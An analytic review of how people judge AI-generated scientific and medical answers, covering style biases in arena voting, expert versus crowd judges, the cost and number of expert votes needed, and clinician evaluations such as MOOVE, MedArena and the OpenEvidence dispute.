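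Answer length still mattered to SciArena's voters. Its coefficient of 0.141 equals about 25 Elo points per standardized unit, the same as o3's lead over second-place Claude Opus 4.1. A model near the top of the leaderboard could gain or lose a position by changing how much it writes.

The researchers may also have responded to other visible signs of quality. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 comparisons to find out why o3 did so well, and credited it with more detail, more precise terminology, clearer structure and broader coverage. One example is a question about the most widely adopted open-source tools for forecasting the load on cloud computers. The answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash included a warning that the literature seldom names widely adopted tools for this task. The o3 answer contained a longer list of tools, described as "the most commonly adopted open-source stack", but no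 figures on adoption. Zhao and colleagues praise o3's answer for covering more research over a longer period, though a more skeptical reader might have preferred the answer with the warning.

### Whether the voters explain the difference

SciArena and Search Arena differed in how their models got source material, as well as in who voted. On Search Arena each AI model ran its own search, so an answer with many citations often came from a system that had found more material. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 64% of its comparisons when set to use a large amount of search material and 58% with a medium amount. SciArena's models all worked from the same passages, so a long list of citations couldn't indicate a better search. The coefficient for number of citations would probably be smaller on SciArena even if the same people voted on both sites.

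Standardized coefficients are also hard to compare across sites because the size of a unit depends on how much the answers on each site differ from each other. If differences in length are typically twice as large on Search Arena as on SciArena, voters with identical tastes would produce a length coefficient about twice as large on Search Arena, because each unit there stands for twice the difference in length. The published coefficients are 0.334 for Search Arena and 0.141 for SciArena, a ratio of 2.4, so a difference of that size could account for most of the gap. Zhao and colleagues compare the coefficients without adjusting for this.

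SciArena also removed bold type, bullet points and other formatting. On VisionArena, formatting had little influence of its own. The coefficients were 0.05 for bold type and close to zero for lists and headings, compared with 0.27 for length. Removing formatting probably explains little directly, but it might make long answers less appealing, because they are tiring to read without headings or lists.

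These differences in scale can't turn a positive coefficient into a negative one, so the result for irrelevant citations is the best evidence that the two groups judge differently. But Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant citations together with those that contradict the claim, while Miroyan and colleagues counted them separately and found no significant effect for contradicting ones. SciArena's voters might have ignored irrelevant citations and marked answers down only for contradicting ones.

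On both sites, an AI model decided which citations supported the text. If the model often confused supporting citations with irrelevant ones in Search Arena's data, the two coefficients would look alike even if visitors could tell the difference. Miroyan and colleagues report that "irrelevant" citations included cases where the source covered a related topic or the claim departed only subtly from the source, which are easy to mistake for support.

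SciArena's analysis, like Search Arena's, is correlational. An answer that cites the wrong paper is often confused in other ways, and SciArena's voters may have rejected such answers for that confusion without looking at the citations.

### Different questions and different purposes

Visitors to the two sites made different kinds of requests. A third of SciArena's questions asked for an explanation of a concept, and a quarter asked about the state of the art in a field. On Search Arena, about a fifth of requests were for a simple fact, and many others were for recommendations, advice or creative writing. The 11,650 people who used Search Arena during data collection came from 136 countries, and 58% of their requests were in English.

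Preferences that look unscientific can suit the question being asked. Search Arena's visitors slightly favored answers that cited community platforms such as Substack (0.061) or social media (0.057), and slightly disfavored those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). Four researchers whom Zhao and colleagues asked to compare SciArena with commercial tools objected that the other tools sometimes cited blogs and news articles. The type of question may explain this difference. Miroyan and colleagues found that Wikipedia was often too general or out of date for what Search Arena's visitors had asked, as in a question about sports news, and a scientist asking the same question would probably share their preference.

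The questions can affect a ranking even when the judge stays the same. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B on 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. Voters on an open arena write the questions, so a crowd that asks about films and a group of researchers that asks about code could produce quite different scores even if they had the same taste.

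BigCodeArena shows the same effect between leaderboards. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.50 with that of WebDev Arena, a site for comparing AI-written web applications. The correlation rose to 0.68 when Zhuo and colleagues used only their own results for basic web pages. A difference between SciArena's leaderboard and a general one is therefore weak evidence that experts and crowds prefer different answers.

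Existing votes may allow a fairer comparison. SciArena collected votes from both recruited researchers and public users, who saw answers from the same AI models in the same format. If SciArena recorded which group cast each vote, someone could calculate separate style coefficients for the two groups. This wouldn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the recruits had an hour of training and many of the public users were probably researchers too. But it would remove the differences in search, formatting and measurement between SciArena and Search Arena.

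### Working near a specialty and inside it

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the depth of a judge's expertise matters, using questions much like those on SciArena. In one experiment, four computer scientists chose 20 existing questions within or near their area. In the other, five judges each wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. For each question, a judge read three reports, rated them on relevance, coverage and citations, and then ranked them overall, which took about 90 minutes.

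Hwang and colleagues then calculated how often the judge and the automatic scoring system favored the same report in a pair:

| What the judge and the AI system compared | Judges near their specialty | Judges on their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65% | 57% |
| Relevance | 43% | 55% |
| Coverage | 58% | 60% |
| Share of citations that support their claims | 50% | 51% |
| Share of claims with full support | 63% | 53% |

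They conclude that an AI judge evaluates reports more like a researcher from a neighboring area than like a specialist, and that depth of expertise has a significant effect. This is plausible because a specialist knows which claims in the field need strong evidence, and may reject a citation that the other researcher would accept.

The samples are too small to show that depth of expertise made a difference. The first experiment produced 60 pairs of reports and the second 75. With samples of this size, chance alone would often produce gaps of eight points or more, and the largest gap in the table is only about 11. The two experiments also used different questions, the second included a judge whose field was mathematics, and Hwang and colleagues replaced Elicit with another system because they lost access to it. Any of these changes could have affected the figures.

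The study gives firmer evidence that an overall vote reveals little about particular qualities. When Hwang and colleagues compared the judges' overall preferences with the AI system's scores for coverage, they agreed in only 25% of pairs in both experiments. When the researchers used the judges' own ratings of coverage instead, agreement rose to about 60%. The judges evidently had views on coverage that their overall rankings didn't reflect.

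Two groups can therefore choose the same winner for different reasons. A layperson might prefer a report because it is clear, and a specialist might prefer it because it cites the right experiments. Their votes would diverge if a model wrote clearly but cited the wrong experiments. Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall votes only to rank systems and having experts rate specific qualities separately. Their study had no lay judges, so it didn't measure how much worse laypeople would do at either task.

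### An experiment that could settle it

In the arena checks, experts and visitors judged the same answers, but the questions were not scientific. In SciArena and Search Arena, different people judged different answers. Physicians and laypeople have rated the same medical answers, as in Afolabi and colleagues' study, but for different qualities. A decisive experiment would have experts and crowds vote on the same pairs of scientific answers, with the same instructions.

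A study comparing the preferences of experts and crowds would need at least three groups of judges: specialists in the topic of each question, researchers from unrelated fields, and people with no research training. Including the second group would help separate the effect of research skills from that of subject knowledge, since the two usually go together. A historian knows how to read a paper and check a reference but knows no more chemistry than most people. If historians voted on chemistry answers much as chemists do, research habits would matter more than knowledge of the subject, and suitable judges would be far easier to find.

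All three groups should get the same pay, time and access to the cited papers. Otherwise a difference in care could look like a difference in knowledge. None of the judges should have written the questions, and the person who wrote each question should add a short note on what they hoped to learn. This would remove the advantage that visitors have on an open arena.

At least two laypeople and two specialists should judge every pair of answers. The organizers could then compare how often a layperson agrees with a specialist and how often two specialists agree on the same pairs. To detect a gap as small as 80% against 75%, they would need around 1,100 pairs if they treated the two rates as separate samples, and possibly fewer because both rates come from the same pairs. VisionArena's comparison used only 100. The pairs should come from models of varied quality, including some that are close,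 so that judges can't reach high agreement just by spotting the stronger model.

To find out what sways each group, the organizers could edit some answers, choosing at random which answer gets which edit. They might add three irrelevant citations to one answer, pad another with sentences that contain no new information, and change a correct claim in a third to one that its source contradicts. Random assignment would mean that any change in the votes was due to the edit and not to some other quality that tends to come with it. If laypeople favored the answers with extra citations and specialists voted against them, the contrast between Search Arena and SciArena would reflect a real difference between the two groups.

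The organizers should also calculate a separate ranking of the AI models for each group. If agreement on single votes were lower but the rankings were the same, that would suggest that laypeople mostly make random mistakes, which more votes can overcome. If the rankings differed and the edits showed that laypeople favored padding or missed false claims, more lay votes would not help.

The groups might also differ when both answers in a pair are accurate, with laypeople preferring the simpler one. Neither group would then be wrong, and the right choice of judges would depend on who will read the answers. Hwang and colleagues similarly recommend specialists for judging detailed content, but think that researchers from neighboring areas may be better stand-ins for general users, because a specialist's standards can differ from what those users need.

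## What expert votes cost and how many are needed

An experiment in which two specialists judge each of 1,100 pairs of scientific answers needs 2,200 votes. Those votes could cost from about $12,000 to more than $100,000, depending mainly on how long an expert spends on each pair and what an hour of their time costs.

### Hourly pay

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly rates that platforms advertise on their own job boards for training and testing AI models. On December 4, 2026, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour. The median was $37 at Invisible and $114 at AfterQuery. In the AITraining.jobs listing *Geophysics Expert*, the recruiting company Mercor offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing tests of AI models on mineral exploration data.

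Rates in law, medicine and finance vary even more, from a median of $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Some recruiters offer attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Good figures for crowd workers are harder to find. The lowest platform median for English-language roles on the rate card is $12 an hour. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) puts entry-level annotators at $15 an hour, but it is a post on a recruiting company's blog and only a rough guide.

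These are advertised rates for many kinds of work, not just comparing answers. The client usually pays the platform a fee on top of the worker's pay.

Academic projects tend to pay less. *MedFabric* paid its biomedical judges $50 an hour. *KoBLEX* (2025), a test of legal question answering, paid Korean legal experts about $75 for an estimated two and a half hours, or $30 an hour. Students who labeled documents for *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) earned even less, between €13.52 and €18.30 an hour.

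Many papers are vague about pay. Annotators for *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of AI systems that search for papers, earned at least ten times their local minimum wage, or at least $72.50 an hour where the US federal minimum applies. Annotators for *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), which concerns contradictions between peer reviews, earned the usual wage of a doctoral research assistant. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written literature surveys, paid some of its experts "locally-competitive hourly rates", and others helped as a favor.

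The main texts of the SciArena and LitReview Arena papers don't mention pay, so readers can't tell from them what the largest collections of expert votes on scientific answers cost. Kim and colleagues don't mention pay either when they describe how they recruited 45 scientists to judge peer reviews. Their long author list includes people at a natural history museum and a radio astronomy institute, so some of the scientists may have received co-authorship instead of money.

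Expert work that a project gets for free would cost money to replace. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal documents. It valued the time of lawyers from two large firms, who took part through pro bono programs, at $1,000 an hour, and the time of lawyers recruited through the data company Snorkel AI at $125 an hour. The total came to $48,500, or about $16 per judgment, although the project actually spent less.

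### Minutes per judgment

The time that experts spend on one judgment varies even more than their pay:

| Judges | What one judgment covered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' researchers | Two AI-written literature surveys | About 46 seconds |
| Yang and colleagues' lawyers | Two legal documents | 1.9 minutes (median) |
| Wu and Aji's master's graduates | Two answers of about 50 or 100 words | 2 minutes |
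| LMSYS's graduate students | Two chatbot answers, with fact-checking | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Annotators for *When Reviews Disagree* | Two peer reviews, marking and explaining contradictions | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Hwang and colleagues' computer scientists | Three long AI-written reports | 45 to 50 minutes |
| Kim and colleagues' scientists | All the reviews of one paper | 3 to 4.3 hours |

Two minutes per comparison was reasonable because Wu and Aji's answers were short. A person who reads 240 words a minute can read both answers in less than a minute, which leaves time to look up a fact. At two minutes each, the graduates would have needed 176 hours to judge all 5,280 comparisons. Experts cost more than crowd workers, so Wu and Aji gave the graduates only 200.

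The last row is a range because Kim and colleagues report inconsistent figures. They give an average of about three hours per paper, but also say the scientists spent 469 hours on 109 sets of reviews, which is 4.3 hours each. That is roughly seven minutes per criticism, including reading time.

The reported workload for SurveyLens is surprisingly low. Twenty-two experts judged 50 pairs each, or 1,100 in total, and Guo and colleagues estimate that all the experts' work took about 14 person-hours. That leaves at most about 46 seconds per pair, because the experts also spent time choosing between sets of grading criteria. Guo and colleagues also scored each comparison separately for outline, content and references.

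Nobody can read two literature surveys in 46 seconds. The human-written surveys in the collection average 13,700 words. Gemini 3 Pro, without a research tool, wrote surveys about 9% as long, and Qwen3-Max about 21% as long. Reading one survey from each model would take around 17 minutes. AutoSurvey, a system built for this task, wrote surveys about four times as long as the human ones, and reading just one would take almost four hours. The 14 hours could be a misprint. If each expert had worked for 14 hours, each pair of surveys would have taken 17 minutes, which is more believable but still too short for the long surveys.

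In 46 seconds, an expert can scan the headings, compare the lengths and see whether the reference list contains a few familiar names. This may be enough to judge an outline. Outside computer science, an AI judge with criteria written for each field put 83% of pairs of systems in the same order as the experts' votes on outlines did. But 46 seconds is too short to judge whether the text is correct. Experts' votes on content picked the same winner as their votes on outline 69% of the time, but matched their votes on references only 56% of the time. Guo and colleagues suspect that section titles and headings influenced the content votes, and if the 14-hour figure is right, the experts had time to read little else.

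An expert with a few more minutes can check a few more details. In the polysemy example, a judge could find the right month in the cited paper's abstract within a minute or two, but would have to read the methods to learn what the researchers had counted. Reading the methods for several claims in an answer takes half an hour or more.

### The price of one vote

The cost of a vote has a part that depends on how many votes each expert casts and a part that doesn't:

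$$\text{cost per vote} = \frac{F}{v} + \frac{m}{60}\,w\,(1+r)$$

Here *F* is what a project spends on one expert before the first vote, *v* is the number of votes that expert casts, *m* is the minutes per vote and *w* is the hourly pay. Some votes are repeated to check reliability, and *r* is the ratio of these repeat votes to all other votes.

Suppose a project pays $50 an hour and runs a one-hour training session for each expert, as SciArena did. Finding and vetting each expert takes an hour of staff time, and training them takes an hour of the trainer's time. At $50 for each of the three hours, *F* is $150. Suppose also that a vote takes five minutes and repeat votes add 6%. SciArena's 400 second opinions alone were about 3% of its first 13,000 votes, and experts also rejudged some of their own pairs.

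| Part of the cost | 130 votes per expert | 10 votes per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting, vetting and training | $1.15 | $15.00 |
| Five minutes of judging | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Repeat votes | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total per vote | $5.57 | $19.42 |

Training an expert for only ten votes is therefore expensive. SciArena's recruits cast about 130 votes each, so at these prices, paying for each expert's own hour of training would have added less than 40 cents per vote. Projects also have costs that don't depend on the number of experts. *SciMDR* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand scientific papers, spent about five hours in total on writing guidelines, preparing samples and training three graduate students. That expense is noticeable in a project with a hundred votes but trivial in one with thousands.

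Once experts cast many votes each, most of the cost is their time. If each vote takes half an hour and experts earn $90 an hour, the cost per vote rises from $5.57 to about $49. The estimated cost of the 2,200 votes therefore ranges from about $12,000 to $108,000.

A budget should be based on the average time per judgment rather than the median, because a few slow judgments can add many hours. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two documents and 4.7 minutes to score one. The average across both tasks was about 4.8 minutes, higher than either median, even after excluding the 56 judgments that took more than half an hour.

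A crowd worker who earns $15 an hour and spends two minutes on each vote costs 50 cents per vote, about an eleventh of the $5.57 for an expert's vote. If the worker takes five minutes to read properly, each vote costs $1.25, about 22% of the expert cost.

### How many votes it takes to separate two models

Whether the cheaper votes are a bargain depends on how many more of them a project needs. Suppose that model A's answer really is better than model B's on 60% of questions. Random mistakes pull the share of votes for A toward 50%, so judges who are right 90% of the time will prefer A in

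$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$$

of votes, and judges who are right 70% of the time will prefer A in 54%.

The usual 95% margin of error for a share near one half is about 0.98/√*n*, where *n* is the number of votes. For the margin to be as small as the distance from 50%, a project needs

$$n \approx \left(\frac{0.98}{\text{share} - 0.5}\right)^2$$

votes. This gives about 150 votes at 58% and 600 at 54%. These are minimums, because the share in an actual sample will fall below its expected value about half the time, and the result will then be inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of a clear result, a project needs about twice as many votes.

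| Judges are right | Expected share for A | Votes needed, minimum | Votes for an 80% chance | Highest price worth paying, relative to a 90% judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 150 | 310 | 100% |
| 80% | 56% | 270 | 550 | 56% |
| 70% | 54% | 600 | 1,230 | 25% |
| 60% | 52% | 2,400 | 4,900 | 6% |

A crowd that is right 70% of the time is therefore worth using only if each vote costs less than a quarter as much as a vote from experts who are right 90% of the time. This ratio is about the same whether A wins 55% or 65% of the time, because the crowd's lower accuracy always halves the distance between A's measured win rate and 50%, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many votes.

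At the prices above, the 70% crowd is cheaper than the experts, but only slightly if each worker takes five minutes. A 60% crowd is more expensive than the experts whether workers take two minutes or five. Small differences in crowd accuracy can therefore change which group is cheaper, but projects rarely measure them. In Krishna and colleagues' screening test, freelancers' judgments were 90% accurate and Amazon workers' were 62% accurate. If votes on scientific answers were as accurate, one expert vote would be worth 11 crowd votes, and it costs almost exactly 11 times as much as a two-minute crowd vote.

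The 90% figure for expert accuracy may also be too high when two answers are close in quality, which is when a ranking needs the most votes. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study picked the better of two deliberately similar documents only 67% of the time. If experts are right 80% of the time and the crowd 70%, crowd votes are worth buying at up to 44% of the price of expert votes.

SciArena's leaderboard shows how many votes it takes to separate closely ranked models. When Zhao and colleagues calculated the scores, o3 had been compared in 1,076 votes and GPT-5 in 357. o3 led by 29 Elo points, but by a rough calculation the margin of error was about 42 points, so the two could have been in either order. Confirming such a small lead would take about 1,100 votes per model, or 2,200 in total, if each were compared with assorted opponents, but about 560 in total if the two were compared only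 with each other. Random pairing works well for ranking 47 models, but it is an expensive way to find out which of two is better.

### Labeling single items

Some projects need a reliable verdict on each item, for example to build a test for AI judges. Mistakes on one item then can't cancel out against mistakes on another, so several people have to judge the same item, and the majority decides. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right this often:

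| Judges per item | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 7 | 87% |
| 9 | 90% |

Nine such judges are needed to match one expert who is right 90% of the time, compared with four for a ranking. Nine crowd votes at 50 cents each cost $4.50, slightly less than one expert vote at $5.57. At $1.25 each, they cost $11.25, about twice as much as the expert vote. If the judges are right only 60% of the time, about 40 are needed to match the expert.

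### Errors that judges share

All these calculations assume that judges make their mistakes independently. In practice, the same feature often misleads many of them at once.

Suppose again that each judge is right 70% of the time overall, but that one in five items is a trap, such as a long, confident answer with a hidden error. Each judge is right only 30% of the time on traps and 80% of the time on the other items. The majority of nine judges is then right on 98% of the ordinary items but only 10% of the traps, which is 80% overall. Nine hundred judges would also get 80%, because their majority would be right on nearly every ordinary item and wrong on nearly every trap.

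Rankings have the same problem. If experts prefer a model in a share *p* of comparisons and a crowd would prefer it in a share *q* in the long run, the expected squared error of the crowd's result after *n* votes is

$$(q-p)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

Only the second term contains *n*. In the earlier example, where 30% of the crowd always chooses the longer answer, *p* is 60% and *q* is 42%. Going from 100 votes to 10,000 reduces the random part of the error from 4.9 percentage points to 0.5, but it reduces the typical total error only from 18.7 points to 18.0.

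If experts' mistakes are random, an expert who takes two minutes per vote and is right 70% of the time contributes as much to a ranking per hour as one who takes eight minutes and is right 90% of the time. But hurried experts probably make many of the same mistakes, because they all look at headings and length. A project that suspects this should pay for more minutes per vote before it pays for more votes. It could also give some pairs to experts with plenty of time and see whether they choose differently.

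### One vote on many questions or several on a few

A project that can afford 300 votes could collect one vote on each of 300 questions or three votes on each of 100. For ranking models, using 300 questions is nearly always better, because a model's results vary from question to question and a second vote on the same question gives no information about how the model does on others.

If *Q* is the number of questions and *k* the number of votes on each, the uncertainty (variance) in a model's share of votes is

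$$\frac{V}{Q} + \frac{W}{Qk}$$

where *V* measures how much the models' results differ between questions and *W* how much judges disagree on the same question. The total number of votes, *Qk*, is fixed by the budget. The second term therefore stays the same however the project divides its votes, while the first gets smaller with more questions.

In the example with a true win rate of 60% and judges who are right 90% of the time, *V* is 0.154 and *W* is 0.09. Three votes on each of 100 questions, 300 votes in total, are then only as informative as one vote on each of 133 questions. With judges who are right 70% of the time, the 300 votes are as informative as one vote on each of 229 questions, because each vote has more random error and averaging three votes reduces it.

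New questions also cost money to prepare. The formula implies that a second vote on an old question is better value than a vote on a new one if preparing the new question costs more than the price of 2*V*/*W* votes. This threshold is about 3.4 votes with 90% judges but less than half a vote with 70% judges. SciArena's users supplied questions for free, so it made sense to collect one vote on most of them. Yang and colleagues used 30 legal tasks written by former law-firm attorneys and collected about 17 votes on each comparison within a task. Good tasks of that kind are expensive, but with only 30, the results may depend on which ones the researchers chose.

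Projects need some repeat votes to measure agreement. LitReview Arena went further and had several matched experts judge the same pair where possible, then took the majority verdict. Majority verdicts suit its second purpose, providing fixed labels for testing AI judges.

### Lawyers comparing and scoring

Asking experts to compare answers may also be cheaper than asking them to score each one. To test this, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write three documents for each of 30 tasks, meant to be "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", following instructions about qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. Lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the documents. Each lawyer compared the three versions in pairs on some tasks and, on the others, scored each version with a rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points.

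| Result | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Single judgments that favored the better version | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation of the combined ranking with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |

In the third row, Yang and colleagues counted a tie between two rubric scores as half right. The lawyers' individual comparisons were only moderately accurate, but combining them produced almost exactly the intended order, as the calculation for majority votes predicts. The majority vote of 17 people is right about 93% of the time if each person is right 67% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each is right 54% of the time.

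Much of this result may be due to length. The better versions were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the weaker documents to reverse which one was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better versions. If the same share applies to all the comparisons, lawyers would favor the better version about 56% of the time without the effect of length, barely more than the 54% for rubrics. But length may have helped the rubric scores too. Yang and colleagues also note that careful legal work often needs more words, so a preference for length isn't necessarily a mistake.

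The rubrics may also have suited the task poorly. When Yang and colleagues looked at one criterion at a time, versions of different quality received the same score in about three-quarters of cases. Rubrics that rewarded depth and precision more directly might have done better.

The time saving is probably real, but scientific answers may take longer to judge. Each lawyer compared three documents in three pairs, so they read only one new document per comparison on average, while a SciArena voter reads two new answers for every vote. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the lawyers' speed may have come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer document.

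*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers. A bare preference doesn't show what is wrong with an answer or whether it is good enough to use. Experts could give a reason for each criterion as they compare, which *SoK* lists as untested, but writing the reasons would use up some of the time that pairwise comparison saves.

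## What expert preference leaves out

An expert can pick the better of two answers without thinking either is good. If two AI models both recommend a dangerous dose, one of them still wins the vote. The winning answer may also contain an error that the expert missed, or noticed but accepted because the rest of the answer was more useful. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from medicine, where some projects asked clinicians to rate the safety of answers as well as choose the better one.

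### Votes and safety ratings on MOOVE

On MOOVE, a platform for testing medical AI, clinicians compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. They also rate both answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) analyzed 26,804 votes on 13 models by more than 736 clinicians from at least 28 countries. It counted any rating of −1 or −2 as a failure. A −1 means the answer could mislead or omits something important, and a −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading.

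Their results table covers 12 of the models, here in order of preference:

| Model | Preference score (Bradley–Terry) | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
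| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

GPT-OSS, the clinicians' favorite, had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it would win 79% of votes against Llama 3.3, which failed well under half as often. Elhassan and colleagues contrast GPT-OSS with the "more conservative" Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed only 7.2% of the time and was almost as popular with clinicians. Across all 12 models, preference and harmlessness failures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.06 in the table, although a figure in the paper gives −0.61.

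Comparisons between the models are unreliable because they didn't all answer the same questions. Each specialty chose which models to test, and only models that accept images had to interpret electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians marked 86.9% of the electrocardiogram answers as inaccurate, so a model that received many of them would score poorly. In pathology, 38.2% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 3.6% in reproductive health. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, reports that clinicians also write some of MOOVE's cases to induce errors, so these failure rates don't represent everyday use.

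The votes themselves are more informative than the comparison of models. In about 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who voted had also rated both answers:

| The preferred answer was | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher than the rejected one | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Rated the same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Rated lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that in 46% of votes, the preferred answer was not rated less harmful than the other. But most of those votes were ties on harm, and many of the tied answers may have been equally safe. When clinicians rated one answer as less harmful, they preferred it 93% of the time.

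But a clinician who overlooks an error will probably both prefer the answer and rate it as accurate, so the 2% to 4% of contradictions excludes the errors that voters missed. A second clinician would have to check the answers independently to find those errors, and the two might still disagree, because clinicians on MOOVE agreed only weakly about which answer was safer (kappa 0.306 in *MeditronFO*).

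Elhassan and colleagues also conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing, surface features scored 0.59 at predicting votes, and ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.55. But the surface features included clinicians' ratings of completeness, even though an incomplete answer can harm a patient by leaving out a warning. The two groups also overlapped heavily, since all the features together scored only 0.73. These figures show that clinicians cared about more than safety, but not that they cared most about style.

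### What clinicians on MedArena wanted

MedArena admits only clinicians and collects their votes, but not safety ratings. By November 1, 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. *MedArena* (2026), by Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues, reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ranked first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

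Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro into first place and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking down to third, though most models kept similar scores. Bold type had the largest style coefficient, 0.63, which means that an answer with one more standardized unit of bold type would win about 65% of votes against an otherwise equal rival. Length had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for other features, although the median preferred answer was longer than the median rejected one (4,386 characters against 3,804).

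Clinicians explained only 153 of their votes. About a third of the explanations praised depth and detail, a fifth concerned accuracy, and a tenth concerned references or up-to-date guidelines. An AI model assigned each explanation to a single category, so one that praised both detail and accuracy counted toward only one of them.

Some clinicians did catch serious errors. One recognized a microscope image as a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, and rejected an answer that described a balloon-shaped structure that wasn't there. Another noticed that an answer cited a paper that didn't exist.

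Most clinicians can't have checked that carefully. Two answers of typical length total roughly 1,300 words, which takes more than five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Half the votes took less than 55 seconds, and only about one in ten took more than five and a half minutes. A clinician who already knows the subject can skim for what matters, but will easily miss a wrong dose in a paragraph they skip. The researchers acknowledge that persuasive but incorrect answers could win too often.

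### The OpenEvidence dispute

In June 2026, two groups of researchers had physicians judge many of the same AI products and reached opposite conclusions. The dispute centered on OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company estimates 40% of physicians use it.

Eric Oermann and colleagues published the first study in *Nature Medicine* on June 12. They compared two specialized tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. Part of the study used MedQA, a set of questions like those on the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria that physicians wrote. The general models scored higher on both. In the part closest to practice, physicians scored answers to 100 real questions from doctors. The general models averaged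 3.52 to 3.62 out of 4, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17, according to Dennstädt in *Medicine*, a report for the German news site heise.

The other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), also used questions from practicing physicians, a set called Real-POCQi. This time OpenEvidence won on every criterion. On accuracy, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. The same difference was about −2 points for both Gemini and Claude, and −21 for GPT-5.5.

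| | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin | Researchers with no affiliation to OpenEvidence, which ran the survey and paid the judges |
| Questions | 100 that doctors had asked a GPT system at NYU Langone | 620 that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, slightly reworded |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
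| Judges | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, each given questions in their own specialty |
| Task | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Compare two answers |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, ease of verification |

Both sides have faced questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the study by Oermann's group, alleging that the group published it after being refused access to OpenEvidence's software for a competing product. Oermann told Spichak that the group had disclosed its relevant interests as the rules required. For Real-POCQi, OpenEvidence helped design the data collection and emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 completed the survey. Feng and colleagues fixed their statistical plan in advance and analyzed the results without knowing which product was which.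 These steps protect the analysis but can't correct for who answered the emails, and physicians who dislike OpenEvidence may have been less likely to respond.

OpenEvidence also complained that general models could have seen the MedQA and HealthBench questions during training, an argument Kucharski discusses in *Benchmark bickering*. The concern is reasonable for public tests, but it doesn't explain the physicians' scores on the 100 real questions.

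Each study took its questions from users of one competitor's product, and doctors may ask different products different things. Adam Rodman, a physician who was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. When Feng and colleagues used HealthBench questions instead, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 14.1, so the choice of questions probably explains some of the disagreement.

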